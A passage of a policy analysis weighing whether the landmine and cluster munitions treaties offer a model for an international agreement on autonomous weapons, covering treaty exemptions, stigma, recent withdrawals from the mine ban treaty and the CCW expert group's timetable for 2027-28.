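Negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty made it easier to join by writing exemptions. The treaty does not cover a weapon that releases fewer than ten heavy submunitions, provided each is designed to detect and engage a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself. Germany and France could therefore keep artillery shells whose submunitions use sensors to search for vehicles. Such shells might count as autonomous weapons under the GGE's broad description. An outside treaty on autonomy would face the same pressure for exemptions, since armies that own these weapons would want to keep them.

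Campaigners reply that treaties also affect states that never join, because they stigmatise a weapon and give governments, companies and banks a clear standard. Some evidence supports this. Landmine Monitor, a research project of the campaign against mines, reports that the number of countries producing anti-personnel mines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States has hardly used such mines since the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the political climate among its reasons. Singapore has not joined either treaty, but its main arms company said in 2015 that it no longer made either weapon.

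It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused. The United States fought few wars after 1991 in which its commanders would have wanted minefields, and some producers may have dropped an unprofitable product. The stigma also did not prevent the use of these weapons once a large land war began in Ukraine. Russia has laid mines across much of the front, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. The stigma seems to influence companies with foreign customers and governments that care about their allies' opinion, but to have little effect on an army that believes it needs the weapons to avoid defeat.

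### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, counts the recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty among several setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus and argued that they might need mines to slow an invasion. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty while at war, because a withdrawal made during a war takes effect only when the war ends. So in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for.

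About 160 states remain in the mine ban treaty, so it hasn't collapsed. The departures suggest that these five governments took it seriously, since they left openly instead of staying in and laying mines in secret. But they left because Russia, a dangerous neighbour, had never joined, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would have the same weakness from the start. According to the Guardian, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a CCW protocol. Russia could in principle have joined that protocol too. Ukraine seems much less likely to accept limits in a treaty that Russia had boycotted, while Ukrainian manufacturers are building drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

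This is the best argument for staying in the CCW, but it depends on Russia eventually accepting rules there. If Russia vetoes a protocol or declines to join one, Ukraine and Poland are in the same position as they would be under a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

### Are autonomous weapons too different from mines?

An anti-personnel mine is in one sense a simple autonomous weapon, because it explodes when someone steps on it and nobody decides whom it kills. The landmine treaty dealt with a similar question about trucks and drivers. It banned mines designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" but not anti-vehicle mines, although those also kill people. A new treaty could ban drones designed to find people and permit drones designed to find trucks. That would still leave the problem of drones that can do either after a software change.

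Stigma would be harder to create than it was for landmines, however. Investigators can dig up a mine and identify it, and its victims in the 1990s were visible, with common estimates above 20,000 deaths and injuries a year. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a pilot or software chose a drone's target, so a government accused of an autonomous attack can deny it. NPR cites a UN figure that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, which may well move the public, but it adds that people remain in control of such drones for now. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover those deaths, even if campaigners relied on them to argue for it.

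The two-tier approach makes this worse. The landmine treaty bans a kind of weapon outright, so anyone can understand an accusation that an army broke it. If a treaty allowed autonomous drones within limits on area and duration, critics would have to show that an army had let one search for too long. The clearest rule available is a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC blog returned to this ban on 3 December, in a post whose title cited an "urgent need to revisit" it. The GGE left the ban out of its text. A conference of willing states could include it but would probably lose some members, perhaps including Britain and France, so the core group would have to choose between a clearer rule and more signatories.

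An outside treaty could also influence what happens inside the CCW. After the cluster munitions treaty was adopted, and probably partly because of it, the United States proposed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only munitions made before 1980, and Russia, China and India were willing to work on it. In 2011 about 50 states, most of them members of the stronger treaty, blocked the protocol because they feared it would legitimise the newer weapons. Supporters of an outside treaty on autonomous weapons might face the same decision, and it isn't obvious that a strong treaty without Russia and the United States would protect more people than a weak one with them.

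### What the GGE could settle in 2027

The GGE meets twice in 2027, in March and from late August. Tariq Rauf told Deen that even if it achieves little, an "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons would also need a majority willing to change venue. That willingness is doubtful, since nobody has hosted a negotiation in the five years since Coyle's appeal. The new mandate also gives cautious governments a respectable reason to wait. It is not a legal obstacle to negotiating elsewhere, because CCW experts went on discussing cluster munitions while Norway's process was under way.

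The March session should show whether the GGE can work at all. If Russia again disputes the role of observers and the group loses several of its ten days, treaty supporters will find it easier to persuade France or Germany that the CCW is blocked. There should be a draft by the end of the second session. If it contains no prohibition or limit that goes beyond existing law, even in brackets, that would suggest the 2028 text will resemble the September 2026 report. The American delegation might accept a binding text that only restated current law, and treaty supporters would then have to decide whether they wanted one.

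The UN calendar gives supporters a reason not to wait for the GGE to finish. Its final report is due at the CCW parties' meeting in 2028, and in recent years those meetings have fallen in November, after the First Committee's main session. States that want to see the outcome before asking the General Assembly for a conference will ordinarily have to wait until October 2029, and talks could hardly begin before 2030. If they decide in October 2027, a month after the GGE's second session, a conference could open in 2028. A core group that organised its own conference could move sooner, as Norway did in 2006, but one government would first have to offer to host it.
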